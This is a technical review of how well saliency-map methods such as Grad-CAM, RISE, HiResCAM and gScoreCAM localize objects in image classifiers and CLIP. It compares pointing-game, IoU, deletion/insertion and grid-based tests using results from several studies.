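Grad-CAM and RISE lose almost the same number of points in every row, so the gap between them hardly changes. If averaged gradients made Grad-CAM much more likely than RISE to confuse neighbouring objects, or if large mask cells made RISE much worse at finding small ones, the drops should differ more. But the subset combines small targets with distractors, so the two errors could cancel, and its scores can't separate them.

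The drops in the table understate the effect, because "all cases" includes the difficult ones. If 35% of the VOC cases are difficult, as in the sample from Elliott and colleagues, ResNet-50's accuracy on the other cases would be about 90% with RISE and 95% with Grad-CAM. With either method, accuracy would then be about 12 points lower on the difficult cases than on the others.

Image size also matters more than the choice between RISE and Grad-CAM, at least for VGG16. On VOC, Elliott and colleagues found RISE ahead of Grad-CAM by 0.1 percentage points overall and 1.4 on the difficult subset. When they enlarged the photographs by a factor of 1.5, Grad-CAM's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 89.1% overall and from 74.0% to 77.7% on the difficult subset. Enlarging a photograph adds no detail, but each object then covers more cells of the feature maps, and the network makes predictions for more regions.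 They didn't test RISE on the enlarged photographs because its TorchRay version accepts only one image size.

Fong and colleagues tried to deal with object size more directly. Their method searches for the region of a given area that raises the class score most when the rest of the image is blurred. They combined the results for four areas, and chose smaller areas for COCO than for VOC. With ResNet-50, the method reached 78.7% on the difficult VOC cases, about the same as RISE. Adjusting the region size to the dataset evidently did not make small targets easy.

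All these scores are from 2018 and 2019 and come from tests on two older CNNs. They support a modest preference for Grad-CAM over RISE with ResNet-50, but not with VGG16 on VOC.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion scores that Sakowicz also used. Both scores average the model's probability for the class it originally predicted as pixels change in order of saliency, so they need no annotations. Deletion sets the most salient pixels to zero first, so a low score is good.

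Insertion starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the hottest pixels first, so a higher score is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur because sharp-edged pieces on an empty canvas can mislead the model. An oval piece, for example, might look like a balloon. They didn't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

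The table compares RISE and Grad-CAM on these scores. It includes a test on industrial images from *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026). They started insertion from an image of zeros instead of a blurred one, so scores from different years aren't directly comparable.

| Images | Network | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, RISE |
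|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2018 | ResNet-50 | 0.123 | 0.108 | 0.677 | 0.727 |
| ImageNet, 2018 | VGG16 | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.615 | 0.666 |
| ImageNet, 2019 | VGG19 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Wafer maps, 2026 | ResNet-18 | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.531 | 0.858 |
| Product photographs, 2026 | ResNet-18 | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |

RISE was better on both scores in the 2018 test, but Elliott and colleagues found almost no difference in their 2019 comparison. They also showed that a map's smoothness strongly affects its scores. Blurring the heatmaps from their own method improved insertion from 0.54 to 0.63 but worsened deletion from 0.07 to 0.12, so a difference of 0.01 between two methods means little.

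### Four heatmaps for one photograph

ImageNet photographs mostly show one class, so these scores don't show how deletion and insertion behave with several objects. An invented photograph can illustrate this. It contains two dogs and a cat, each covering 10% of the image. The model gives "dog" a probability of 1 if at least half of either dog is visible and 0 otherwise, regardless of the cat. Pixels with equal heat are removed or added in random order, and for IoU every pixel with any heat counts as highlighted.

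| Heatmap for "dog" | Pointing game | IoU | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dogs equally hot | Hit | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Only one dog hot | Hit | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Both dogs, with the cat slightly cooler | Hit | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Both dogs, with the cat slightly hotter | Miss | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The deletion score is much worse when the heatmap leaves out a dog. The first dog disappears early, but the probability stays at 1 because the second dog is among the pixels with no heat, which are deleted in random order. But the heatmap that concentrates on a single dog gets the best insertion score in the table, because half of one dog is enough for a high probability.

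The third row shows that both scores can miss spill entirely. They depend only on how the pixels rank by heat, so they are the same whether the cat has 99% of the dogs' heat or 1%. Deletion removes both dogs before it reaches the cat, and by then the probability is already 0.

Scores are also hard to compare between photographs when some contain several instances. If the photograph contained only one dog, a perfect heatmap would get 0.05 for deletion and 0.95 for insertion. With two dogs, the equally good map in the first row scores worse on both. In Sakowicz's tests, RISE's scores also got worse as the number of instances rose, although those photographs differed in object size too.

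Klotz and colleagues give a real example of redundancy from a satellite image. They removed pixels in order, starting with those that a Grad-CAM map scored highest for "agricultural land". The model still gave this class a probability of 0.98 after they removed the top 10% of pixels, and 0.64 after they removed half. Similar fields remained elsewhere in the image, so the slow decline doesn't show that the map was wrong.

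### Testing RISE with its own kind of mask

Deletion also resembles RISE, since both set hidden pixels to zero. If a grey patch on the grass lowered the "dog" probability because the network had never seen such patches, RISE would highlight the grass. Its deletion score would then improve, because covering the grass would lower the probability again.

This overlap probably helps RISE, but it can't explain all of its advantage. In 2018, RISE also beat Grad-CAM on the insertion test, which used a blurred background. That test is still closer to RISE than to Grad-CAM, because like RISE it measures the probability while only parts of the image are visible.

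The industrial results show that RISE can get a poor deletion score even when RISE and the deletion test both fill erased pixels with zeros. RISE scored much better than Grad-CAM on wafer maps, which are small charts of the working and faulty chips on a silicon disc, with zero standing for the empty background. It scored much worse than Grad-CAM on photographs of manufactured products, where the same fill was used. The model had to decide whether each product was defective, and an erased patch may itself look like a defect, which could keep the probability of a defect high whichever pixels are erased.

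On the same product photographs, RISE's heatmaps overlapped the annotated defects more than Grad-CAM's did. For ResNet-18, the IoU was 0.165 with RISE and 0.133 with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM had the better deletion scores, so a developer's choice between the two would depend on which measure they used.

The fill can change the ranking of methods. Jia and colleagues repeated deletion on the wafer maps with blur instead of zeros. The deletion score of a vision transformer explained by Attention Rollout, which combines the attention values from all layers, rose from 0.221 to 0.693. ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM rose only from 0.486 to 0.559 and moved into first place. They didn't include RISE in this check, so it is unknown whether its advantage on wafer maps would hold with a different fill. A comparison on photographs with several objects should use at least two kinds of fill, and the ranking is trustworthy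 only if it stays the same.

### Should overlap count as evidence?

IoU seems to be the best of the four scores in the invented example because it falls for both spill and missing instances, but this depends on the dogs being the same size. If the large dog covers 20% of the image and the small dog 1%, a map that leaves out only the small dog still has an IoU of 0.95. A map that covers both dogs and also a cat occupying 10% of the image has an IoU of 0.68. Averaging a separate score for each instance would give the small dog more weight.

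Draelos and Carin's more basic objection to IoU is that it can't distinguish a bad explanation from an accurate explanation of a bad model, such as one that recognizes trains by their rails. Either may produce a low score. Asking people whether a heatmap is focused on the object has the same problem.

Draelos and Carin argue that nobody can draw the correct reference map by hand, because if people could tell which locations a network had used, they wouldn't need an explanation method. Draelos and Carin conclude that a mathematical proof is the only way to know whether a method is faithful to a type of model.

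Their own experiment on VOC 2012 is good evidence for the first part of this argument, because ranking the methods by overlap would have favoured Grad-CAM over the provably exact HiResCAM.

But requiring a proof is too strict. The HiResCAM proof doesn't cover a VGG16, an object detector or RISE, and many other methods in use have no comparable proof. For these, tests are the only option, and localization can be a useful test if the researcher knows in advance that the model relies on the target. Heat on a distractor then counts against the method, because the model didn't rely on that part of the image. Even Petsiuk and colleagues, who criticize localization scores, accept that pointing accuracy should be high for a model that relies on objects.

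Knowledge of which parts of an image affect the score has to come from somewhere other than the heatmap. Researchers can build images and networks so that only one part can affect the score, as in some tests on grids of pictures. On ordinary photographs, they can replace the distractor or the background and check that the target's score stays the same. This is weaker evidence because the replacement may introduce new cues, and a model may use the background only when it can't recognize the object. It would still be more informative than assuming that the model used the dog every time it correctly predicted "dog".

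Draelos and Carin do accept IoU for a different purpose, which is to help judge the model when the explanation method is provably faithful. They interpret the low IoUs of their own networks this way, but there are other possible causes. A heatmap that covers only a dog's head has a low IoU even though all the heat is on the dog, and a coarse grid puts heat outside the outline of a small object. Measuring the share of heat inside the object would solve the first problem but not the second.

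### Which scores are consistent?

Klotz and colleagues tested ten metrics on satellite scenes in 2025. Their three datasets have between 1.7 and 3.0 land-cover labels per image on average. For 512 images from each dataset, they disturbed the image or the network, sometimes so slightly that the predicted class stayed the same, and sometimes strongly enough to change it. A reliable metric should give similar values and the same ranking of methods after a slight disturbance, and clearly different values after a strong one. They combined these requirements into a reliability score, with 1 as the ideal:

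| Type of metric | What its two metrics measure | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Largest and average change in the heatmap under slight noise | 0.79 and 0.68 |
| Randomization | Change in the heatmap with random network weights, or for another class | 0.68 and 0.60 |
| Complexity | Spread of the heat, by entropy and by a measure of inequality | 0.63 and 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | Effect of removing hot segments and hot pixels | 0.60 and 0.56 |
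| Localization | Share of the hottest pixels on the target, with two rules for how many to count | 0.52 and 0.51 |

The localization metrics did worst mainly because a single class often fills a satellite image. Every pixel then counts as part of the target, so any heatmap gets a perfect score, even one made after a strong disturbance. The pointing game has the same flaw, but its difficult subset largely avoids it because targets there cover less than a quarter of the image. The metrics' low reliability on satellite scenes is therefore a weak argument against using them for small objects in photographs.

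Redundancy affected the faithfulness metrics. On one dataset, when Klotz and colleagues filled removed segments with the average value, the reliability of the segment-removal metric was 0.64 if they removed the most important segments first and 0.75 if they removed the least important first. With black as the fill and the most important segments removed first, it was 0.61. Removing the least important segments first is insertion in reverse. Like insertion, it would favour the heatmap that leaves out one of the dogs in the two-dog example, so the more reliable version is less suitable for finding missed instances.

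High reliability in this test means that a metric behaves consistently, not that it rewards correct heatmaps. Klotz and colleagues also scored random heatmaps, which came first in average robustness on two of the three datasets and in one of the randomization metrics on all three. A method that always highlights the centre of the image would also be perfectly robust. Jia and colleagues saw nearly this on wafer maps, where one network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted much the same region whatever the input. These maps had a stability score of 0.89, higher than the 0.85 for the transformer's maps, which followed the defects better.

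The satellite study covers Occlusion, LIME, Grad-CAM and two methods that pass relevance backwards through the network, but not RISE or HiResCAM. Omitting HiResCAM matters less, because with the usual pooling its maps for these ResNets would match the Grad-CAM maps. The study has no such substitute for RISE, because Occlusion removes one region at a time and can behave differently from RISE on scenes with redundant regions.

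## Tests on composite images where the right answer is known

When researchers cut the connection between part of an image and the class score, HiResCAM's formula assigns no heat to that part. Grad-CAM and most other CAM variants still highlight it if it contains the target class, and RISE gives it noisy heat. Unlike tests on ordinary photographs, these tests use images where we know for certain that one part can't affect the score, but they require unusual networks. In an ordinary ResNet, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same map at the last layer.

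### The grid pointing game

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, introduced a version of the pointing game that needs no object boxes. They arranged photographs of different classes in a square grid, ran the model on the whole grid and made one heatmap for each class. The score for the photograph in cell c is

L(c) = positive heat in cell c / positive heat in the whole grid

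A perfect map scores 1, and a map with evenly spread heat scores 1/n² in an n by n grid. That is 0.11 for the 3 by 3 grids that Böhle and colleagues used and 0.25 for the 2 by 2 grids in most of the tests below.

This score counts all the positive heat, whereas the standard pointing game checks only the hottest pixel. If a "cat" map has 60% of its heat in the cat's cell and 40% on the other photographs, it scores 0.6. Background inside the right cell also counts as correct, so a faithful map isn't penalized when the model recognizes trains by their rails. However, heat on the wall behind the cat counts as much as heat on the cat.

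The photographs must be ones that the model classifies correctly and with confidence. Böhle and colleagues point out that a heatmap can only be expected to highlight a photograph that the model recognizes when it is shown alone. If the heat is similarly low in every cell, the score is random.

Scores also depend on the model. *DAVE* (2026) reports that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, has grid scores between 30% and 34% on conventional models but about 60% on B-cos models, whose layers respond strongly only when their weights align with the input. *B-cos Networks* (2022), which introduced these models, reports almost perfect scores for the maps that follow directly from their weights. A low grid score can therefore come from either a poor heatmap method or a network that mixes evidence across the grid.

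### Two dogs in one grid

The grid pointing game assumes that only the target's own photograph affects the score for its class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid that breaks this assumption, with one breed of dog at the top left and another at the bottom right. The model classifies both dogs correctly when they are shown alone, but in the grid the second dog also affects the score for the first dog's breed. The example uses Occlusion, which covers one region at a time, so the heat on the second dog reflects a real change in the score.

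Requiring confident predictions doesn't prevent this. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a spaniel a score of 12 for "spaniel", 7 for "terrier" and much lower scores for all other classes. Softmax turns these scores into 99.3% for "spaniel", even though the score for "terrier" is also high.

An exact heatmap can score below 1 on these tests. In a pooling network, suppose the terrier's photograph contributes 6 to the "terrier" score, the spaniel's contributes 2 because both dogs have fur, and the other two photographs contribute nothing. CAM's map shows these contributions correctly and scores 6/8, or 0.75, while a map that wrongly left out the spaniel would score 1.

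VGG's fully connected layers take an input of 7 by 7 cells, the size of a single photograph, so Rao and colleagues slide them over the larger grid and pool the results. A 2 by 2 grid has 64 window positions, and only four of them cover exactly one photograph. The other 60 cover parts of two or four, which makes it even less clear which photograph the evidence should come from.

### Cutting the connections with DiFull and DiPart

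Rao and colleagues changed the network to make the right answer certain. In their DiFull test, each of the four photographs passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, a copy of the layers that turn feature maps into class scores. The other three photographs can't affect the score from the top-left photograph's head, so a saliency map for that score is wrong if it highlights any part of them.

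This is cleaner than covering the other photographs, because a grey patch can itself affect the score. The test also needs no more computation than the ordinary grid.

DiFull also repeats one class in the top-left and bottom-right corners. These might show two different goldfish, while the other two photographs belong to other classes. A method that highlights any goldfish will highlight both corners, although only one of them can affect the score it is supposed to explain.

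DiPart is a less artificial version of DiFull. The whole grid passes through the convolutional layers together, and only the heads are separate, so cells near a border can pick up features from the neighbouring photograph. The two tests gave similar results. For methods that place heat correctly in DiFull, DiPart added only a narrow strip of heat along the border.

The 2022 experiments used VGG11 and ResNet-18. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, added VGG19, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet, and found the same overall pattern in all seven networks. They used ImageNet photographs that the model classified with at least 99% confidence.

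Each method produced 2,000 heatmaps per test. The ordinary grid test used 500 grids with four target photographs each. DiFull and DiPart each used 1,000 grids with two targets per grid, because only the corners with the repeated class counted.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer and explains only the few layers after it, while a method that assigns heat to pixels explains the entire network. Rao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare the two directly, so they ran every method at three depths: the image itself, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. At the two layers inside the network, they treated the earlier layers as fixed preprocessing and the feature maps as the input.

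This is how HiResCAM enters the comparison under a different name. Input-times-gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient. When the inputs are the last feature maps and the products are added up over all maps, the result is

Σₖ gₖ(i) · Aₖ(i)

which is HiResCAM's formula. Rao and colleagues note that an earlier paper had called this version DetGrad-CAM.

They present the scores as box plots. The table summarizes the pattern in words.

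| Method | Where it is applied | Ordinary grid | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Last layer | Good | Worse, heats both copies |
| Input-times-gradient (HiResCAM) | Last layer | Comparable to Grad-CAM | Near perfect |
| Input-times-gradient | Image | Close to chance | Near perfect |
| LayerCAM | Last layer | Poor for about half the maps | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | Last layer | Poor for about half the maps | Heat both copies |
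| Occlusion | Image | Weaker than at later layers | Near perfect |
| RISE | Image | Poor | Poor |

For LayerCAM and the three methods in the row below it, the description of the ordinary grid comes from VGG19.

The two rows for input-times-gradient show how much the layer matters. On the ordinary grid, its pixel-level heat was almost as likely to fall outside the target's photograph as inside it. At the last layer, the same formula did about as well as Grad-CAM. When Rao and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the image instead of the last layer, it highlighted edges in all four photographs, and its median score was lower than that of evenly spread heat.

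The pixel-level noise isn't entirely random, though. Blurring the maps improved them greatly in some networks, because nearby positive and negative values partly cancelled. In one grid that included a dog and a wolf, input-times-gradient highlighted the areas around both animals, while the blurred map was positive only on the dog.

Rao and colleagues also blurred the VGG19 maps from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. With a blur window 257 pixels wide on a grid of 448 by 448 pixels, these maps outscored last-layer Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid. A 129-pixel window raised the rank correlation between their scores and Grad-CAM's from 0.30 to 0.78, so the two methods tended to succeed and fail on the same grids.

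The blur helped input-times-gradient much less on ResNets. The likely cause is batch normalization, which centres the values between layers and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. A VGG19 with batch normalization behaved like the ResNets. Blurring also spreads some heat across the borders between photographs, which slightly lowered the DiFull scores.

### Why Grad-CAM heats both copies

For a ResNet, the DiFull result follows from the formulas. Each photograph occupies 7 by 7 = 49 positions of the last feature maps, and the whole grid has 196. The top-left head averages each feature map over its own 49 positions and multiplies the average by wₖ. The gradient is therefore

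gₖ(i) = wₖ/49 in the top-left photograph, and 0 in the other three

HiResCAM uses these gradients where they are, so the other three photographs get no heat. Grad-CAM averages them over the whole grid:

αₖ = (1/196) · 49 · (wₖ/49) = wₖ/196

Grad-CAM(i) = ReLU( (1/196) · Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i) ) at every position

Within the top-left photograph, the two maps have the same pattern after the ReLU. Outside it, Grad-CAM shows the ordinary CAM map, as if the other photographs were still connected. If the two goldfish produce equal heat and the other two photographs produce none, Grad-CAM scores 0.5. Any heat on those two lowers the score.

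In an ordinary ResNet, which pools over the entire image, the same heatmap would be correct, because both goldfish would raise the "goldfish" score. Grad-CAM's map becomes wrong only when the researchers disconnect the second goldfish from that score. DiFull is a fair test of whether a method handles disconnected regions, but it is not a reason to replace Grad-CAM with HiResCAM at the last layer of a ResNet.

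On the ordinary grid, input-times-gradient and Grad-CAM should also give identical positive heat at the last convolutional block of ResNet-152, because average pooling directly follows it. Their similar scores confirm the algebra but provide no new evidence about either method.

The VGG results are more informative because VGG's gradients can differ by position. Input-times-gradient and Grad-CAM still did about equally well on the ordinary grid, which suggests that averaging the gradients causes little extra spill between classes that the model distinguishes confidently. But the sliding classifier probably makes VGG's gradients more uniform than usual, because most positions lie in many overlapping windows. The two methods may differ more in a VGG that processes a single photograph normally.

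### What a perfect DiFull score leaves open

HiResCAM was certain to get a near-perfect score on DiFull, because a position that can't affect the class score has zero gradient and therefore zero heat. Small losses come only from enlarging the map, which blurs heat across the borders.

This property holds in any network and at any layer, so it is more general than the HiResCAM proof, which covers networks with one fully connected layer. But a zero gradient doesn't mean that a region has no effect on the score. In the earlier example, where either of two dogs was enough for a score of 1, both gradients were zero although the model depended on the dogs. HiResCAM can therefore leave out something the model depends on, and DiFull doesn't test for that.

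Rao and colleagues call good localization on DiFull necessary but not sufficient for a faithful method, because the test doesn't measure whether heat is in the right place within the target's photograph. For example, the noisy pixel-level maps are nearly perfect on DiFull but close to chance on the ordinary grid.

LayerCAM has a similar gap between the two tests. Because it discards negative gradients, it can highlight the wrong animal in the ordinary grid. In DiFull, the wrong animal has neither positive nor negative gradients, so this error can't occur. For a photograph of a cat among dogs, LayerCAM's weaker result on the ordinary grid seems more relevant than its perfect result on DiFull.

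Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards and divides it among the inputs of each layer, did best overall in these tests, but its scores depended strongly on its settings. With a low weight for positive contributions, it localized poorly on the ordinary grid, especially when it assigned heat to pixels.

LRP can also fail when a network is changed in a way that leaves its scores the same. Rao and colleagues added two neurons to a DiFull network that both collected activations from the disconnected photographs. The neurons had opposite signs and cancelled each other, so every class score stayed the same. But the LRP rule Rao and colleagues used counts only positive contributions, and it moved nearly all the heat to the disconnected photographs. This change wouldn't affect HiResCAM, because two networks that compute the same score from the same feature maps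 also have the same gradients.

The grids rarely contain small objects, because every photograph in them is the same size and most ImageNet pictures show one large object. Objects from different photographs also never overlap, because straight borders separate them, whereas in a real scene a cat may sit in front of a dog. We can't tell from good results on these grids how a method will handle small or overlapping objects.

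### How much of RISE's low score comes from the test?

Rao and colleagues found that RISE did poorly in all three tests and at all three depths. When they sorted the maps by score and averaged them in groups, about half localized well and the rest were noisy. They attribute this to the random masks, which give heat to a disconnected region whenever it is visible together with the target.

The tests on grids used 1,000 masks for RISE, while Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 to 8,000. The number was reduced to limit computation, because the grids have four times as many pixels as a normal input. RISE gave similar results in a smaller set of experiments with 6,000 masks, so the reduced number probably isn't the main cause of its results.

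How the test counts heat may matter more. RISE's published formula gives a location with no influence on the model a value of P, the target's average probability over all masks. No location can get more than 2P, because a mask's value is at most 1 and averages 0.5.

In DiFull, three of the four photographs have no influence. Even with unlimited masks, the highest possible score is then

2P / (2P + 3P) = 0.4

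The score would reach 0.4 only if every pixel of the target's photograph were indispensable. In a more realistic case, each photograph covers 12 mask cells and only one of the target's cells is essential. That cell has a heat of 2P and the other 47 cells have P, so the score is 13/49, or about 0.27. This is barely above chance, even though the hottest cell is the essential one.

More masks would remove noise but not this constant background, which fits the result with 6,000 masks. The background could also explain why RISE does much better in the standard pointing game, where a constant background doesn't change which pixel is hottest.

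Still, it is uncertain how much of the result this explains. The limit of 0.4 applies only if the maps contain the background. Rao and colleagues write that they weighted the masks by the change in class confidence, which may mean they used a different formula. Good localization in about half the maps also suggests that something other than a constant background varied between images. Repeating the test after subtracting P from every RISE map would answer the question without new model runs.

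The result suggests that, for ordinary networks, the total RISE heat on an object is a poor measure of how much the model used it, because unused regions get heat too. The grid scores are weaker evidence that RISE points to the wrong object.

### A network that can't see the bottom of the image

DiFull builds its disconnected regions into an already trained network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead trained a network with a dead zone, a strip at the bottom of the image that could not affect the network's output.

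They began with a theoretical result for a small network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one fully connected layer. All weights from the lower half of the pooled feature maps are zero, and the remaining weights are random. If the network has more than 20 feature maps, the average Grad-CAM heat at position i over all random weights satisfies

E[Grad-CAM(i)] ≥ (V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/(16π)) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

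Here V is the number of feature maps, h by w is their size before pooling, and h′ by w′ is their size afterwards. τ² is the variance of the random weights, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the summed squared pixel values in the image patch at position i. The right-hand side doesn't depend on whether position i is in the half that the network can use. Any patch that isn't completely black gets positive heat on average, and the bound rises with the number of feature maps.

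The theorem is correct that Grad-CAM does not account for the missing connections, but showing that the average heat is positive proves little. Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes negative values, so the average is positive unless the heat is always zero, and random weights will sometimes produce positive heat by chance. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the problem matters in a trained network.

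Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16 so that its last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they set the weights from the lowest nine rows of cells to zero and kept them at zero during training. The five remaining rows also respond to pixels further down, so only the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the model's output.

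With the mask, the network's first answer was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The correct class was among its top five answers for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4%. The researchers suggest that the loss was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 images, each with one image per animal class. In each STACK-MIX image, the top 170 pixel rows come from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another photograph of the same class. For STACK-GEN, they prompted an image generator for pictures of one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, then cropped the pictures so that one animal was mainly in the dead zone and the other above it.

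Their measure takes the square root of the summed squared heat in the dead zone, divides it by the same quantity for the whole map, and multiplies by 100. A perfect method scores 0. The result is not a percentage of the heat, and a uniform map would score about 49.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
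| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

XGrad-CAM weights each gradient by the activation at its position before averaging. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that give the masked image the highest class score, and EigenCAM uses the dominant pattern in the feature maps without using the class. All the methods except HiResCAM apply a single weight to each feature map and highlight the dead zone.

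Grad-CAM's value of 22.7 means the typical heat in the dead zone was about two fifths as strong as in the rest of the image, which is easily visible in an overlay. Results varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX, so small differences such as the one between Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM mean little. EigenCAM put about as much heat in the dead zone as a uniform map would.

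Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM scored only slightly lower than Grad-CAM, so avoiding gradients doesn't solve the problem.

The images are close to a worst case because the dead zone always contains an animal of the same class, which probably activates the same feature maps. An image with a distractor or plain grass at the bottom would presumably get less heat there. Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't include such images, so their figures don't show how often Grad-CAM heats an unused region in general.

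An ordinary ResNet can't develop this kind of dead zone in its final layer, because average pooling gives every position the same weight. The experiment applies more directly to networks such as VGG16. Training is unlikely to set a whole region's weights to exactly zero, but it can make some positions count much less than others. Grad-CAM would hide that difference, and its map might show two animals as equally important when the model relied mostly on one.

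HiResCAM's zeros again follow from its formula, but in this network the enlarged map makes the opposite error, leaving areas blank that can affect the score. The lowest nine rows of feature-map cells all have zero gradients, so the map is blank over 61% of the image. Only 24% of the image is out of the network's reach. Pixels in the other 37% that is blank can still affect the score through the visible cells above them. A blank area in an enlarged HiResCAM map therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the object there.

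## Tests on CLIP: gScoreCAM against RISE, HilaCAM and the CAM family

On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gScoreCAM puts a box on the named object more often than RISE and most CAM methods. Most of that advantage comes from Score-CAM, which gScoreCAM speeds up. gScoreCAM does no better than HilaCAM when both explain the same CLIP model. None of the comparisons below includes HiResCAM.

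### Naming the object to find

OpenAI trained CLIP on images and captions from the web. As Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Grad-ECLIP*, one network turns the image into a list of numbers F_I, another turns the text into a list F_T of the same length, and the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = F_I · F_T / (‖F_I‖ ‖F_T‖)

Training pushes this score up for images and captions that belong together and down for other pairs.

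CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so the text takes the place of the target class. For the photograph with two dogs and a cat, a user can request a heatmap for "cat" or "dog", or try to describe just one of the dogs. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the heatmap for "toy" highlighted three toys, and adding a colour narrowed it to the intended one. In another, "young horse" strengthened the heat on the young horse but left some on the others.

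The score still depends on the whole photograph, so a distractor can change it. Suppose the cat and the dog each add a vector of length 1 to F_I, and the two vectors are at right angles. If the score for "cat" is 1 with only the cat in the picture, it falls to 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both animals, because the dog's vector turns F_I away from the text vector. The classes therefore compete a little even without softmax.

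### Choosing 300 of 3,072 feature maps

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *gScoreCAM*, started from Score-CAM, which masks the image with each feature map and weights the map by the resulting score. RN50x16, a large CNN version of CLIP, has 3,072 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, so Score-CAM has to run it more than 3,000 times per heatmap. gScoreCAM needs about a tenth of that:

1. Run the model forward and backward once to get the feature maps and the gradients of the CLIP score.
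2. Average the gradient over each feature map and keep the 300 maps with the highest averages.
3. Apply Score-CAM to these 300 maps and ignore the rest.

The average in step 2 is Grad-CAM's channel weight, but gScoreCAM uses it only to choose the feature maps. The final weights are Score-CAM's, so they are all positive and can't cancel heat on a distractor.

Chen and colleagues suspect that CNN heatmaps look noisy on CLIP because its feature maps respond to a wider variety of things than those of an ordinary classifier, including written words. Using all of them would then add heat from irrelevant parts of the image. In their measurements, a random feature map overlapped the target with an IoU of 0.145, while the best one reached 0.76, so the choice of feature maps can matter. They didn't measure an ImageNet classifier the same way, so these results can't confirm that CLIP's feature maps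 are noisier.

Their test with different numbers of feature maps only weakly supports the explanation. The scores are box accuracies in percent, explained in the next part.

| Feature maps used | ImageNet-v2 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the highest gradients | 49.83 | 15.72 |
| 100 with the highest gradients | 54.97 | 19.25 |
| 300 at random | 55.12 | 18.55 |
| 300 with the highest gradients | 56.61 | 20.83 |
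| 500 with the highest gradients | 57.38 | 20.89 |
| All 3,072 (Score-CAM) | 57.78 | 20.43 |

Irrelevant feature maps are probably not the main problem, because leaving out nine tenths of the maps gained only 0.4 points on COCO and lost 1.2 on ImageNet-v2. Even 300 random maps scored 18.55 on COCO, compared with 11.59 for Grad-CAM, so about 7 points of gScoreCAM's 9-point lead over Grad-CAM remain without the gradient ranking.

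gScoreCAM's clear benefit is speed. On the same graphics card, it took 7.4 seconds per heatmap, while Score-CAM took 55.8. RISE, with 8,000 masks, took 166.6 seconds.

### From a heatmap to a box

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on three sets of photographs. ImageNet-v2 mostly shows one object near the centre, and COCO shows everyday scenes with objects of many sizes. In PartImageNet, the target is part of an object, such as a bird's head. The text given to CLIP was only the class name, or the class and part names for PartImageNet.

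For COCO and PartImageNet, *gScoreCAM* drew a box from each heatmap using a method given in its appendix. It enlarged the heatmap and split the pixels into hot and cold with Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates the two groups. It then drew a box around each connected hot region and kept the largest. That box counted as correct if its IoU with the annotated box was at least 0.5.

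For ImageNet-v2, they instead chose the best of 20 thresholds for each method and averaged the accuracy over required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

These are the results for two CNN versions of CLIP, in percent:

| Method | ImageNet-v2, RN50x16 | COCO, RN50x16 | PartImageNet, RN50x16 | ImageNet-v2, RN50x4 | COCO, RN50x4 | PartImageNet, RN50x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrad-CAM | 24.24 | 5.60 | 2.93 | 18.94 | 6.11 | 5.01 |
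| RISE | 41.39 | 7.26 | 8.69 | – | – | – |
| LayerCAM | 43.70 | 9.19 | 12.42 | 47.01 | 9.87 | 13.36 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 44.15 | 9.68 | 6.57 | 46.23 | 10.68 | 8.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.90 | 11.59 | 10.91 | 32.61 | 9.86 | 9.60 |
| Group-CAM | 50.85 | 13.06 | 6.16 | 22.77 | 1.29 | 3.01 |
| Score-CAM | 57.78 | 20.43 | 15.76 | 57.99 | 21.31 | 15.39 |
| gScoreCAM | 56.61 | 20.83 | 16.34 | 58.76 | 22.17 | 16.22 |

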